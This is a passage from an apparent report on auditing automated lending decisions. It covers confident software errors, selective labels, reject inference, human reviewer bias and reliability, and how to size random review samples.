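Suppose a credit bureau changes the format of its reports, and the lender's software starts reading every missed payment as a blank. Applicants who recently fell behind on their bills appear to have clean records. Their estimated chance of default falls further below the cut-off, so the software becomes more confident about them and the low-confidence flag misses them. A flag for unfamiliar cases misses them too, because clean records are the most familiar kind. A reviewer who compares the bureau's original report with the data the software used can see the problem in a single file.

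Training labels, the recorded outcomes that software learns to predict, can also be wrong. Suppose one of the lender's collection offices used to record a default after a single late payment, while the others waited three months. The software learns that people in that office's region are bad risks and rejects them with high confidence. If the lender tests the software on past cases left out of training, the predictions will look accurate, because the same office recorded those outcomes too. More data recorded this way would raise the software's confidence without correcting the error.

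Policy rules often have no confidence score. Westpac's system ignored customers' declared living expenses, and it made the same mistake every time. A flag calculated from a credit score cannot reflect an error in a rule that runs after the score. A random sample would have sent some of those loans to a reviewer, but the reviewer would have caught the error only by checking the file against the proper rule instead of repeating the system's calculation.

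### Automated car loans in the pandemic

An economic shock can make a prediction wrong even when every entry in the file is correct. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared automated and human underwriting of American car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Software in this market sends an application to a credit analyst if the terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval or the data are incomplete or inconsistent. A waiter whose restaurant was about to close in March 2020 could have had a good credit score and consistent paperwork.

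Lenders don't usually assign applications to people or software at random, so simply comparing default rates would be misleading. Khoei found two lenders, the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, at which the chance of automated underwriting jumped at particular credit scores. At Nissan, it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720; at Volkswagen, it rose by 20 points at 660 and 24 at 700. Borrowers just above and just below these scores were otherwise similar, so the jumps worked somewhat like random assignment. The comparison used 179,968 loans from 2018 to 2022, all to borrowers whose scores were within 20 points of a jump.

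Before the pandemic, default rates did not differ significantly between automated loans and loans approved by people. After it began, the automated loans defaulted more often. The gap grew by 3.6 percentage points for defaults within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 months and 14.3 points within 36 months, though the 12-month result is statistically weak.

These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 26 points for the 36-month figure. They also can't hold for automated loans in general, since only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months. The method measures the effect only for borrowers whose underwriting depended on which side of the jump they fell on.

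A broader comparison of about 4.5 million loans found smaller differences in the same direction. Defaults rose more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that used both methods, by 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6 points over the same three periods, though the lenders may have differed in other ways. The increase was largest among borrowers with low credit scores.

Khoei attributes the gap to models that relied on past data. Relief programmes and stimulus payments had temporarily raised credit scores, so some borrowers looked safer just as their jobs became less secure. Human underwriters could allow for this, and they lent less relative to the value of the car. Lenders could not retrain the software until they had seen how the new loans performed. The gap later narrowed, which would fit with the models having been retrained. Automated loans also became relatively more expensive, which may explain some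 of the extra defaults.

The study shows that the reliability of automated decisions changed greatly while the usual grounds for referral stayed the same. It didn't measure the software's confidence, so it doesn't directly show that flags would have missed these loans. Software outperformed human underwriters in the randomised experiment by Jansen and colleagues, but this study suggests that result may not carry over to a crisis.

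The Review of Finance's *Models behaving badly* describes a platform that connected small businesses with online lenders. During the pandemic, in March 2020, applications more than doubled at their peak and the applicants' credit quality improved, yet by late March loan offers had fallen to less than a tenth of their own peak. The lenders evidently didn't need a random sample to notice that something was wrong, and they largely stopped lending. But checking a random sample of current decisions could have given them an early idea of which loans were still sound.

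### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

Wrongful approvals leave repayment records, which eventually reveal some of the errors. The borrower may default, and the lender can add that result to the data it uses to train the next version of its software. Wrongful rejections leave no repayment record because the lender never makes the loan. In a year, the invented lender makes 720 wrongful approvals and 1,080 wrongful rejections.

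*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and four colleagues, named this difficulty. In its example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, so the known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants. In lending, the software's decisions determine which outcomes the lender sees. If the software wrongly rejects nearly everyone with a certain kind of job, the next version will have almost no examples of such people repaying, and it will probably reject them too.

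Missing outcomes also distort tests of the software. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues showed this with a simulation in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024). When they tested a scoring model on applicants the lender had already approved, the test predicted that about 1.4% of the loans the model accepted would go bad. In a representative sample of applicants, the figure was about 21%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found similar distortions in the accuracy and fairness of credit algorithms.

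More data from the same process won't solve the problem. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are known for only a quarter of a population, and half of those are good. One model predicts a good outcome for everybody and another a bad one. They are equally accurate on the known quarter, and more records from that quarter would not show which is better overall. If all the hidden outcomes are good, the optimistic model is wrong for 12.5% of people and the pessimistic one for 87.5%. If all the hidden outcomes are bad, these figures are reversed.

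Mansouri also examined 390,644 applications to LendingClub from 2012. They included 180,903 from people with credit scores below the platform's minimum of 660, none of whom received a loan. Mansouri compared three models by the size of their worst 5% of prediction errors. Two of the three pairwise rankings reversed when the comparison included estimated outcomes for all applicants. Those estimates extended patterns from approved borrowers to people unlike any of them, so the new ranking isn't certain either.

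Random file review can find rejections that break the lender's rules, because a reviewer doesn't need a repayment record to see that the software misread a payslip or misapplied a rule. But it can't show whether the cut-off itself is too strict, because the reviewer can't tell whether someone who was correctly rejected under the policy would have repaid.

### Reject inference

Lenders have long estimated the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. The crudest method assumes that every rejected applicant would have defaulted. Another trains a model on approved loans and uses it to predict outcomes for rejected applicants. A third gives extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble rejected applicants. Each method depends on an assumption about how rejected applicants compare with approved borrowers.

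Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more cautious version. It leaves out the rejected applicants most like the approved ones, since they add little, and those least like them, since predictions about them are unreliable. A simple model then predicts outcomes for a random part of the remainder, and the lender adds only the most confident predictions to the training data. The lender then trains a stronger model and repeats the process until the results stop improving.

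In their simulation, this recovered about a quarter of the performance the lender had lost because of the missing outcomes. They also tested nine methods on small loans in Spain, and only four did better overall than ignoring rejected applicants. With the best method, 22.1% of the loans the model would accept went bad, compared with 23.9% when they ignored rejected applicants. Treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter raised the figure to 31.4%.

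Reject inference is only a partial repair because it predicts outcomes with a model that has seen only approved borrowers. If that model is confidently wrong about newcomers to the country, its mistakes enter the training data as if they were real outcomes. Leaving out the least familiar applicants reduces this risk, but the lender still knows little about them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even if the records contain everything relevant to the decision.

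Estimated outcomes were more useful for judging a model than for training one. Kozodoi and colleagues gave each rejected applicant a random outcome based on an existing risk score, measured the model's performance, and averaged the results over many repetitions. On the Spanish data, this cut the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. They estimated that better evaluation would add about $29 of profit per $375 loan, compared with $3 from better training.

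Differences between human decision makers can also provide information about missing outcomes. If a lenient loan officer approves people whom a strict one would reject, their repayment records help show whether the strict officer's rejected applicants would have repaid. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds a correction on this idea and tests it on 10,459 home loan applications with artificially hidden outcomes. A lender where one system makes nearly all the decisions has few of the differences this method needs.

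### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can find out whether people it would normally reject repay their loans by approving a small random share of them. The Spanish data include a similar sample. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), Kreditech, the German company that provided the data, granted loans to 1,967 customers without scoring them. They included both people the software would have approved and people it would have rejected.

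Of these 1,967 loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the company's normal approvals. That difference amounts to about 530 extra bad loans.

The unscored loans also help estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid, which the company could otherwise only have guessed. The company had historically approved between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the unscored customers were typical of all applicants, between about 16% and 27% of the people it rejected would have repaid. Most of those rejections may still have been reasonable, since few lenders would accept an applicant with a three in four chance of default.

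Suppose the invented lender approves 30 of its 3,000 automated rejections by lottery each month. About 29 of the 30 will be people it was right to reject. If approving each of those 29 costs €1,000 on average, the lottery costs about €29,000 a month, whereas reviewing the same 30 files costs €600. The lender will also have to wait a year or more for the repayment results. It could save money by offering smaller loans or by drawing more often from people near the cut-off. If it drew unevenly, it would have to record each person's chance of selection to correct for this.

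These loans can also harm borrowers. A borrower who defaults may face debt collection and a damaged credit record, and the lender expected the default and made the loan partly to collect data. Applicants have not agreed to take part in an experiment. If the lender tells them that its software would have rejected them, some will turn the loan down, and the remaining borrowers will no longer be a random sample. Two people with identical finances will also get different answers because the lender chooses at random.

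But ordinary rejections also harm people who would have repaid, who may go without a car or borrow elsewhere at a higher price. A lender that never tests its rejections cannot know how many such people there are. It can limit the harm from testing by keeping the loans small and excluding anyone who plainly can't afford the repayments, although it will then learn nothing about the people it excludes. The case for a lottery is strongest for small loans to people just below the cut-off and very weak for mortgages, because a family that can't repay can lose its home.

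### Complaints, drift monitors and a second model

A lender that relies on complaints instead of random review can't tell how many errors its system makes, because many wronged applicants never complain. Ten complaints could come from 20 errors or from 2,000. Complaints do have one advantage over random review, since applicants know things about themselves that the file doesn't contain.

A drift monitor compares current applications or decisions with past ones and raises an alarm if they change. It might catch the broken credit bureau feed on the first day, when missed payments disappeared from the data, weeks before a monthly sample would. It would not catch a policy rule that had been wrong from the start, or a biased training label, because nothing would change. In the pandemic, a monitor that checked only for worse credit scores would have missed applicants whose scores had risen.

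A more serious objection to random samples is that a targeted search can find confident errors faster. Lakkaraju and colleagues sorted cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence, had someone check a few from each, and then concentrated on the groups where errors turned up. On pictures of cats and dogs, this did better than selecting cases at random, picking the least confident ones, or picking those most unlike the training data.

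Mansouri found a similar advantage in an experiment with hidden loan outcomes. Revealing about 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors when the method chose which to reveal, and 16% when the choice was random. These loans had been made, so their outcomes existed, but no search can reveal how someone would have repaid a loan they never received.

Lenders that have a suspicion about where errors lie should use such methods, but the search by Lakkaraju and colleagues works only if errors cluster and the recorded features can describe the clusters. If the features are uninformative, the researchers note, no algorithm can do better than blind search. Their method changes how a lender divides its human reviews, but a person must still check the selected cases, which the method picks at random within each group.

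A second model could check all 9,000 automated decisions, which is more than a team of reviewers could manage. How much it helps depends on how much its information differs from the first model's. It may well detect the applicant's misread income if it reads the original payslip, but it will probably reach the same decision if it uses the same recorded figure. A second model trained on the same biased labels would also have the same bias.

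*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) shows that the faults an automated check finds depend on the information it uses. In a controlled test, the stated confidence was wrong for two equally large subgroups, but the errors cancelled out at each confidence level. A check that used only the confidence scores missed the problem, while one that also used subgroup information detected it. For a different kind of distortion, the check based on scores alone worked better. A lender would have to know what kind of fault its system had to choose the right check.

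Suppose the invented lender's second model disagrees with 300 of the 9,000 automated decisions, and reviewers find that 100 of those 300 are errors. This is a good result, because it catches two thirds of the 150 errors that the flags missed. The other 50 are among the 8,700 decisions on which both models agree. The lender can't learn that number from either model, and might reasonably assume that it is zero. To estimate the number, the lender would need people to check a random sample of those 8,700 decisions.

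## What a human reviewer can establish from a file

People who check a random sample of those 8,700 decisions will make mistakes too. Some files also involve questions that even a careful reviewer cannot settle, because the answer depends on how strictly someone reads the policy or on whether the applicant would have repaid. Before the lender can calculate an error rate from its reviewers' objections, it needs to know what the objections are based on and how often they are wrong.

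### Faults, judgements and predictions

A reviewer can prove a fault when the file contains the evidence. If a payslip shows €2,500 a month and the software recorded €5,200, anyone who compares the two will agree that the record is wrong. Policy breaches, such as Westpac's use of the wrong figure for living expenses, can be just as clear to a reviewer who has the application and the policy. This works only if the lender keeps the original documents, because a reviewer who sees only the data the software extracted has no reason to doubt the €5,200.

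Other disagreements are matters of judgement. Suppose the invented lender's policy requires a stable income. One reviewer thinks seven months of steady salary is enough for a newcomer to the country, while another wants a full year. Neither has misread the file, and the policy doesn't settle which of them is right.

A reviewer may also disagree with the software's prediction, for example by expecting an applicant with an estimated default risk of 9.8% to stop paying. The file can't prove the reviewer right. If the lender rejects the applicant, there will be no repayment record to check. Even if the lender approves the loan, one result would show little, since about nine in ten such borrowers should repay. The lender would need results from hundreds of loans to learn whether the reviewer's predictions were better than the software's.

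Counting every disagreement as an error mixes faults in the decision with differences in judgment. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 automated rejections and would have decided 30 of them differently. In 12 files the reviewer points to a specific fault, in ten they read the policy more generously, and in eight they expect the applicant to repay. A lender that counts all 30 will report an error rate of 10%, although the reviewer identified a specific fault in only 4% of the files. The reported rate will also change whenever a stricter or more generous reviewer joins the team, even if the software stays the same.

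A reviewer who would also have rejected the applicant may overlook a misread income. The decision is still an error because it was based on wrong data. Reviewers should therefore check the data and the rules before they consider the outcome.

A judgement counts as an error if a full and fair review would reverse it. One reviewer's opinion is not enough to establish that it would.

### Double review

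In a double review, two people read the same file without seeing each other's verdict, and a more senior person settles any disagreement. If two reviewers read the same 300 rejections and each object to 12 of them, but only four files are on both lists, the senior person has 16 disagreements to settle.

The reviewers agree on 284 of the 300 files, or 95%. Two people who each picked 12 files at random would agree on about 277, because both would leave most files alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Here it is (284 − 277) / (300 − 277), or about 0.3.

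Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If the same two people worked equally well on the flagged queue, where 20% of provisional decisions are wrong, they would agree on only about 88% of files, yet their kappa would be about 0.56. So the lender can't use kappa to compare how well people review the two queues.

A low kappa does not show whether the policy is vague or the reviewers are careless, so someone has to read the disputed files. If most of the disagreements are about what "stable income" means, the lender needs a clearer rule. If one reviewer keeps overlooking misread payslips, that person needs training or more time.

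The overlap between the lists also helps estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the senior reviewer confirms the four shared objections and two more from each list, so that each reviewer has found six real errors. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's six, or two thirds. If the second reviewer's six are also two thirds of all the errors, there were nine in total. Together the lists contain eight of them, so both reviewers missed the ninth.

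This estimate is rough because it uses so few files, and it assumes that the two people miss errors independently. If neither opens the credit bureau's original report, both will miss every error that a broken feed causes, and the estimate will be too low. A second review of all 300 files would add €6,000 a month at €20 a review, so the lender might have a second person read only a random part of the sample.

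### Whether people add information

Reviewers who disagree with a prediction may know something that the software doesn't. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) tested this in *Second Opinions* with LendingClub data from 2007 to 2020. The platform randomly picked some borrowers for verification by a person, even when their cases did not require it. The researchers compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles.

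Verified borrowers received significantly higher interest rates, and the reviewers' adjustments helped to predict default even after accounting for the software's predictions. Higher rates can also cause defaults because they make repayments larger. The researchers used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate this effect from the reviewers' ability to spot risk, and concluded that reviewers had mainly recognised riskier borrowers.

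The researchers attribute this to reviewers processing the same information differently from the software. Verification may also have produced new facts about borrowers, which would be a simpler explanation. The comparison depends partly on the matching, because LendingClub also verified borrowers whose cases required it, who may have differed in ways the records don't show. The study covers loan prices, not approvals and rejections. In the researchers' model, reviewers also raise rates as a precaution, because they fear blame or are unsure about the software's recommendation. Reviewers with the same fears at the invented lender would object too readily to approvals and too rarely to rejections.

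*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a field experiment with 428 companies that supply goods on credit to other businesses. The companies used software from Credit2B, a credit information platform, that scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit based on their own knowledge, and left the software unchanged for the other half.

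Departures from the recommended limits grew by 18% more among companies with the slider than in the control group. The companies with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's, and fewer debts went to collection agencies.

Human discretion helped almost entirely with private firms that had no public financial statements and no social media accounts. It made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private firms with social media accounts. Among customers that many suppliers were competing for, payment got worse, apparently because suppliers accepted more risk to win orders.

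These results apply only loosely to consumer lending, because suppliers charge no interest on this kind of credit and know their customers from regular orders and conversations. The researchers followed payments for only two months and did not register their choice of subgroups in advance. The platform didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. Costello served on the platform's advisory board.

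A more recent study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), examined 18,490 actual loans that a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. The lender had automated all its decisions from 2021 to mid-2023 and then brought loan officers back. Its software recommends a decision and terms, and one of 24 officers makes the final decision after talking to the applicant online for about half an hour.

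The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the software's recommendations. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans. They did better when their notes contained information from the conversation, such as whether relatives would support the borrower, and worse when they asked for hard data that the software had already processed. The researchers treat these requests as a sign that the officers distrusted the software.

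The average gain is less impressive than it looks because most of the difference in profit comes from the size of the loans. Officers approved loans about 27% larger than the software recommended. The researchers also had to assume that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the software's terms. The officers may have earned more only because they were willing to lend more in a year with few defaults.

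Human decisions can be predictable from data a lender already holds. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) studied commercial loans for which a scorecard set a preliminary risk rating and a manager set the final one. An algorithm predicted the manager's final rating with more than 95% accuracy. Its inputs included people's assessments of qualities such as a company's management, so the predictions still relied partly on human judgement. The result doesn't show whether the ratings were right.

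In the two studies of business lending, people helped most when they could use a relationship or a conversation. A reviewer in the hypothetical lender's flagged queue can phone the applicant. A reviewer in the sampled queue usually has only the documents in a closed file, which makes it easier to prove a fault in the decision than to improve on the system's prediction. The lender can still record reviewers' predictions and compare them with repayments later, but it should leave those predictions out of the error rate.

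### Working conditions

Züger and colleagues interviewed 19 experts, ten of them employees of German lenders, about what affects people who work with automated credit recommendations. Pay was one influence. Staff may be cautious if their bonus depends on accurate forecasts, and more willing to take risks if it depends on the volume of loans. Similarly, a lender that pays reviewers for each file they close would encourage them to agree with the software, because agreeing is quicker.

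Staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may study a case for longer but be less willing to depart from the software's recommendation. Reviewers' reports also depend on whether management welcomes criticism of the system and treats problems such as possible discrimination as errors. Reviewers who find fault with a sampled case are criticizing a decision the lender has already carried out, often under rules that senior managers wrote, and some will keep quiet if they expect trouble.

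Many employees misunderstood the software. Some who used it every day called it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules. Even experts involved in lending sometimes greatly overestimated what it could do. A reviewer who believes the software weighs an applicant's whole situation may assume it has already considered information it never received.

Experience helps people work faster but can mislead them. One bank adviser described colleagues who turned down a sound business customer because the bank had once suffered a default in the same sector. These interviews show how working conditions can affect decisions, but they don't measure the size of any effect.

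### Deference and reviewers' own bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not point out. A reviewer makes the first kind of error by letting a wrong approval stand because the software reported high confidence in it, and the second by skipping the payslip because the file has no flag.

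The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Reviewers would probably also correct fewer wrong decisions if a review form let them agree with one click but required a written explanation for every objection.

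The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested deference among 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. In the lending version, the applicants had received a small sum, which the experimenters tripled, and had decided how much to return. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had returned more.

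One group of participants decided alone, a second received advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants were still just as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one.

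Without AI, participants favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, while the generic system led participants to favour men over women and Germans over Italians. The fair system did not reduce the influence of participants' own tastes on their choices, which was equal in all three groups. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

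Even when the software graded one applicant well above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. The researchers describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The software still changed which groups the professionals favoured.

The experiment is relevant to the invented lender's group B, although it involved small sums and pairs of strangers, and participants chose applicants rather than auditing past decisions. A reviewer who sees that the software rejected someone from that group may give the decision some weight, and may also have private reasons to agree with it. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

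### Hiding the system's verdict

If the software's verdict influences reviewers, the lender can hide it until they have reached their own. The main evidence for this comes from an early experiment by Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They showed each of 732 members of the public short profiles of 40 LendingClub borrowers and asked them to estimate each borrower's chance of default.

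The score for each estimate was 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with default counting as 1 and repayment as 0. A perfect estimate scored 1, and an estimate of 50% always scored 0.75.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.757 |
| Profile and software's estimate | 0.802 |
| Profile and software's estimate, with the outcome revealed after each case | 0.779 |
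| Profile first, then software's estimate and a chance to revise | 0.813 |
| Software alone | 0.823 |

People who had to commit to their own estimate before seeing the software's did best, but only slightly better than people who were simply shown it, and still worse than the software alone. About 26% of the borrowers defaulted, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.806, better than people who saw the profile and the software's estimate together. These results are a further reason not to count a reviewer's prediction as evidence of an error.

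Committing to an estimate before seeing the software's also reduced racial bias in a parallel task, in which 1,156 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. When the software's estimate was higher than people's own, it raised their estimates more for black defendants than for white ones. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the software) to 1 (relying on it entirely), the racial gap in the software's influence was 0.38 when people saw its estimate from the start and 0.07 when they committed to their own first.

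Participants did not judge the software's performance or their own well under any of the methods. More confident participants were no more accurate than others, and in two of the loan conditions they were less accurate. Explaining the software's estimates did not improve accuracy either. The participants were members of the public with little knowledge of lending, so professionals may behave differently, but the results are a reason not to rely on reviewers to sense when the software is wrong.

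The results support showing reviewers the software's decision later rather than hiding it from them. At the invented lender, a reviewer would first read the documents, write down the applicant's income and debts, and apply the policy. The screen would then show the software's figures and decision beside the reviewer's, which would make a misread payslip easy to spot. The lender could also count how often a reviewer abandons a right answer after seeing a wrong one from the software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this measure of automation bias.

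Green and Chen tested predictions, not searches for faulty data, so the benefit of hiding the verdict during file review is an inference. To keep the verdict hidden, the lender should include approvals in the month's sample, because if it contains only rejections, every reviewer knows the verdict before opening a file.

### Mixed queues and planted files

Reviewers who know which queue a file comes from know roughly how likely it is to contain an error, since one flagged file in five contains one, compared with about one in 60 of the others. After 50 sound files in a row, a reviewer may start to skim. If the lender mixes 300 random files into the month's 1,000 flagged ones and hides the labels, about one file in six will contain an error, and the reviewer can't tell which files are likely to be sound.

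Neither Green and Chen nor the Joint Research Centre's experiment tested this remedy, so the main argument for it is the problem of errors of omission. It could also backfire, because reviewers who expect an error in every sixth file may start to see faults in sound decisions. Disguising the files is difficult too, because a flagged applicant is still waiting for an answer while a sampled applicant already has one. The lender could mix the files for the first reading and reveal their status only when the reviewer needs to contact the applicant.

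The lender can test its reviewers by planting files with known errors. It might copy an old application, change the recorded income from €2,500 to €5,200 and leave the payslip unchanged. It also needs to include files that several careful reviewers have found to be sound, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error.

The planted errors measure reviewer sensitivity, the share of real errors that a reviewer notices. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, their sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The sound files measure the false objection rate, the share of sound decisions to which a reviewer objects. If reviewers object to four of 200, the rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 5%.

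These figures apply only to errors like the planted ones. A lender can easily plant a changed income, and reviewers can find it fairly easily, but a lender can't plant a fault that nobody has thought of. If reviewers catch 70% of altered payslips but only 30% of misapplied rules, a test that uses only altered payslips will overstate how many errors they catch overall. The lender should base its test files on a range of errors from past reviews and complaints, and include applicants from both groups.

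Reviewers may learn to recognise test files by old dates or odd formatting, and check those more carefully than the rest. Staff should know that the lender uses such files, even if they can't tell which ones. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will have a reason to share the answers.

### Time for each file

A reviewer who compares every recorded figure with a document needs more time than one who glances at a summary. The lender can give reviewers that time by setting a minimum review time per file, or by assigning fewer files when staff are short instead of asking them to work faster.

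The Chinese loan officers in the study by Chen and colleagues contributed less at the busiest hours and on working days around national holidays. The researchers treat both patterns as signs of mental fatigue, though different kinds of applicants may also have applied at those times. Research on time pressure in other fields is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a paper on pathologists who work with AI, notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

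More time won't help a reviewer who spends it rereading the software's summary. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the software's output is easier than doing the task from scratch. Showing the payslip next to the recorded income might therefore help as much as a longer time limit. The lender can test both changes by giving randomly chosen reviewers either more time or the side-by-side view, and comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch with and without each change.

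### Correcting the count for imperfect reviewers

Even with these precautions, the share of files that reviewers object to will differ from the true error rate. Once the lender has measured how often its reviewers miss errors and how often they object to correct decisions, it can correct for this, much as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Let e be the true error rate, s the reviewers' sensitivity and f their false objection rate. The share of files to which they object, r, has two parts:

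r = s × e + f × (1 − e)

For the invented lender's rejections, e is 3%. With a sensitivity of 70% and a false objection rate of 2%, reviewers rightly object to 0.70 × 3% = 2.1% of files and wrongly object to 0.02 × 97% = 1.94%, for a total of 4.04%. About half of the objections are wrong because sound decisions outnumber errors by more than 30 to one, so even a low false objection rate produces many wrong objections.

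The lender sees only the 4.04%. It can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

e = (r − f) / (s − f) = (4.04% − 2%) / (70% − 2%) = 2.04% / 68% = 3%

The answer depends heavily on the false objection rate. The table keeps r at 4.04% and sensitivity at 70%.

| False objection rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4% |
| 2% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 1.6% |
| 4% | 0.1% |

The estimate depends less on sensitivity. It would be 3.5% if sensitivity were 60% instead of 70%, and 2.6% if sensitivity were 80%. The lender therefore needs to test its reviewers on plenty of sound files as well as on planted errors. With only 200 sound files, it couldn't rule out a false objection rate of 4%, at which almost all the objections would be mistakes.

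Correction also widens the confidence interval. If reviewers object to 12 of 300 files, the corrected estimate is about 2.9%, with an interval of roughly 0.4% to 7.1%, even if the lender knows s and f exactly. With perfect reviewers, the interval was roughly 1.5% to 5.5%.

A senior reviewer can improve the estimate more cheaply by checking the 12 objections, which costs €240. If the reviewer removes all the false ones, about six will remain, or 2% of the sample. Dividing by the sensitivity of 70% again gives about 2.9%, but the interval narrows to roughly 1.3% to 6.1%. The second check also identifies which applicants the lender wrongly rejected, whereas the formula gives only a rate.

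False objections can also make the difference in error rates between groups look smaller than it is. If reviewers detect errors and object falsely at the same rates in both groups, they would object to 2.85% of rejections in group A and 8.8% in group B, about three times the share, although the true error rates of 1.25% and 10% differ eightfold. The correction restores the full difference if reviewers are equally good at finding errors in both groups. If they noticed only half of the errors in group B and the lender still assumed they noticed 70%, it would estimate group B's error rate at about 7% instead of 10%.

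## How sample sizes are chosen

In most of the examples so far, the hypothetical lender reviewed 300 files. That is more than enough to notice a common fault but far too few to rule out a rare one, so the lender has to decide what it wants to learn before choosing a sample size. It may want to see whether errors occur at all, estimate how common they are, or decide whether to stop the software and look for a cause. Each purpose needs its own formula. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that reviewers notice every error and never object to a sound decision.

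### Seeing at least one error

Let p be the share of rejections that are wrong. A file drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, so n files are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the lender needs to bring that probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of rejections are wrong, n is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, which the lender rounds up to 299 files.

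| True error rate | Files for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Cost at €20 a file |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | €580 |
| 3% | 99 | €1,980 |
| 1% | 299 | €5,980 |
| 0.5% | 598 | €11,960 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | €59,900 |

When errors are half as common, reviewers must check roughly twice as many files to have the same chance of finding one. The invented lender, whose rejections are wrong 3% of the time, would probably find an error in the first 99 it reviewed. But it couldn't tell from one error in 99 files whether the true rate was 3% or 0.3%.

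The formula assumes an unlimited number of files, so it overstates the sample needed when errors are rare and the caseload is small. If 0.1% of the month's 3,000 rejections are wrong, there are three errors, and reviewers following the formula would open 2,995 files to find one. Opening 1,895 is enough, because each error-free file they open makes it more likely that the next one contains an error. At an error rate of 1%, the required sample falls only slightly, from 299 files to 284.

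The sample must be larger if reviewers miss some errors. If they notice only 70% of errors, p in the formula becomes 0.7p, and the required sample rises from 299 files to 427.

### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen files and find no errors, the system may still make some, but the lender can calculate the highest error rate compatible with that result. This is the rate p at which a sample of n files would contain no errors only 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 with n = 300.

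There is a shortcut. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3. The equation then reduces to n × p = 3, or

p = 3/n

If a random sample contains no errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of files reviewed. After 300 clean files, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 30 wrongful rejections in a month with 3,000 rejections. After 3,000 clean files, it could be as high as 0.1%. A lender that tells its board "we reviewed 300 files and found no errors" should add that the rate could be as high as 1%.

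The rule gives only an upper limit and puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong on that side, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval splits the risk between its two ends. The rule is also inaccurate for very small samples. For five files with no errors, it gives an upper limit of 60%, while the exact equation gives 45%.

### Estimating a rate

A lender that already knows it makes errors will want to know how many. If it drew many samples of n files, the share of errors would vary from one sample to the next with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples would land within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate. Setting that distance equal to the margin the lender is willing to accept, e, and solving for n gives

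n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For an error rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence, the required sample size is 3.8416 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456.2, which rounds up to 457 files.

When the files come from a limited caseload of N decisions, a correction reduces the number:

corrected n = n / (1 + (n − 1)/N)

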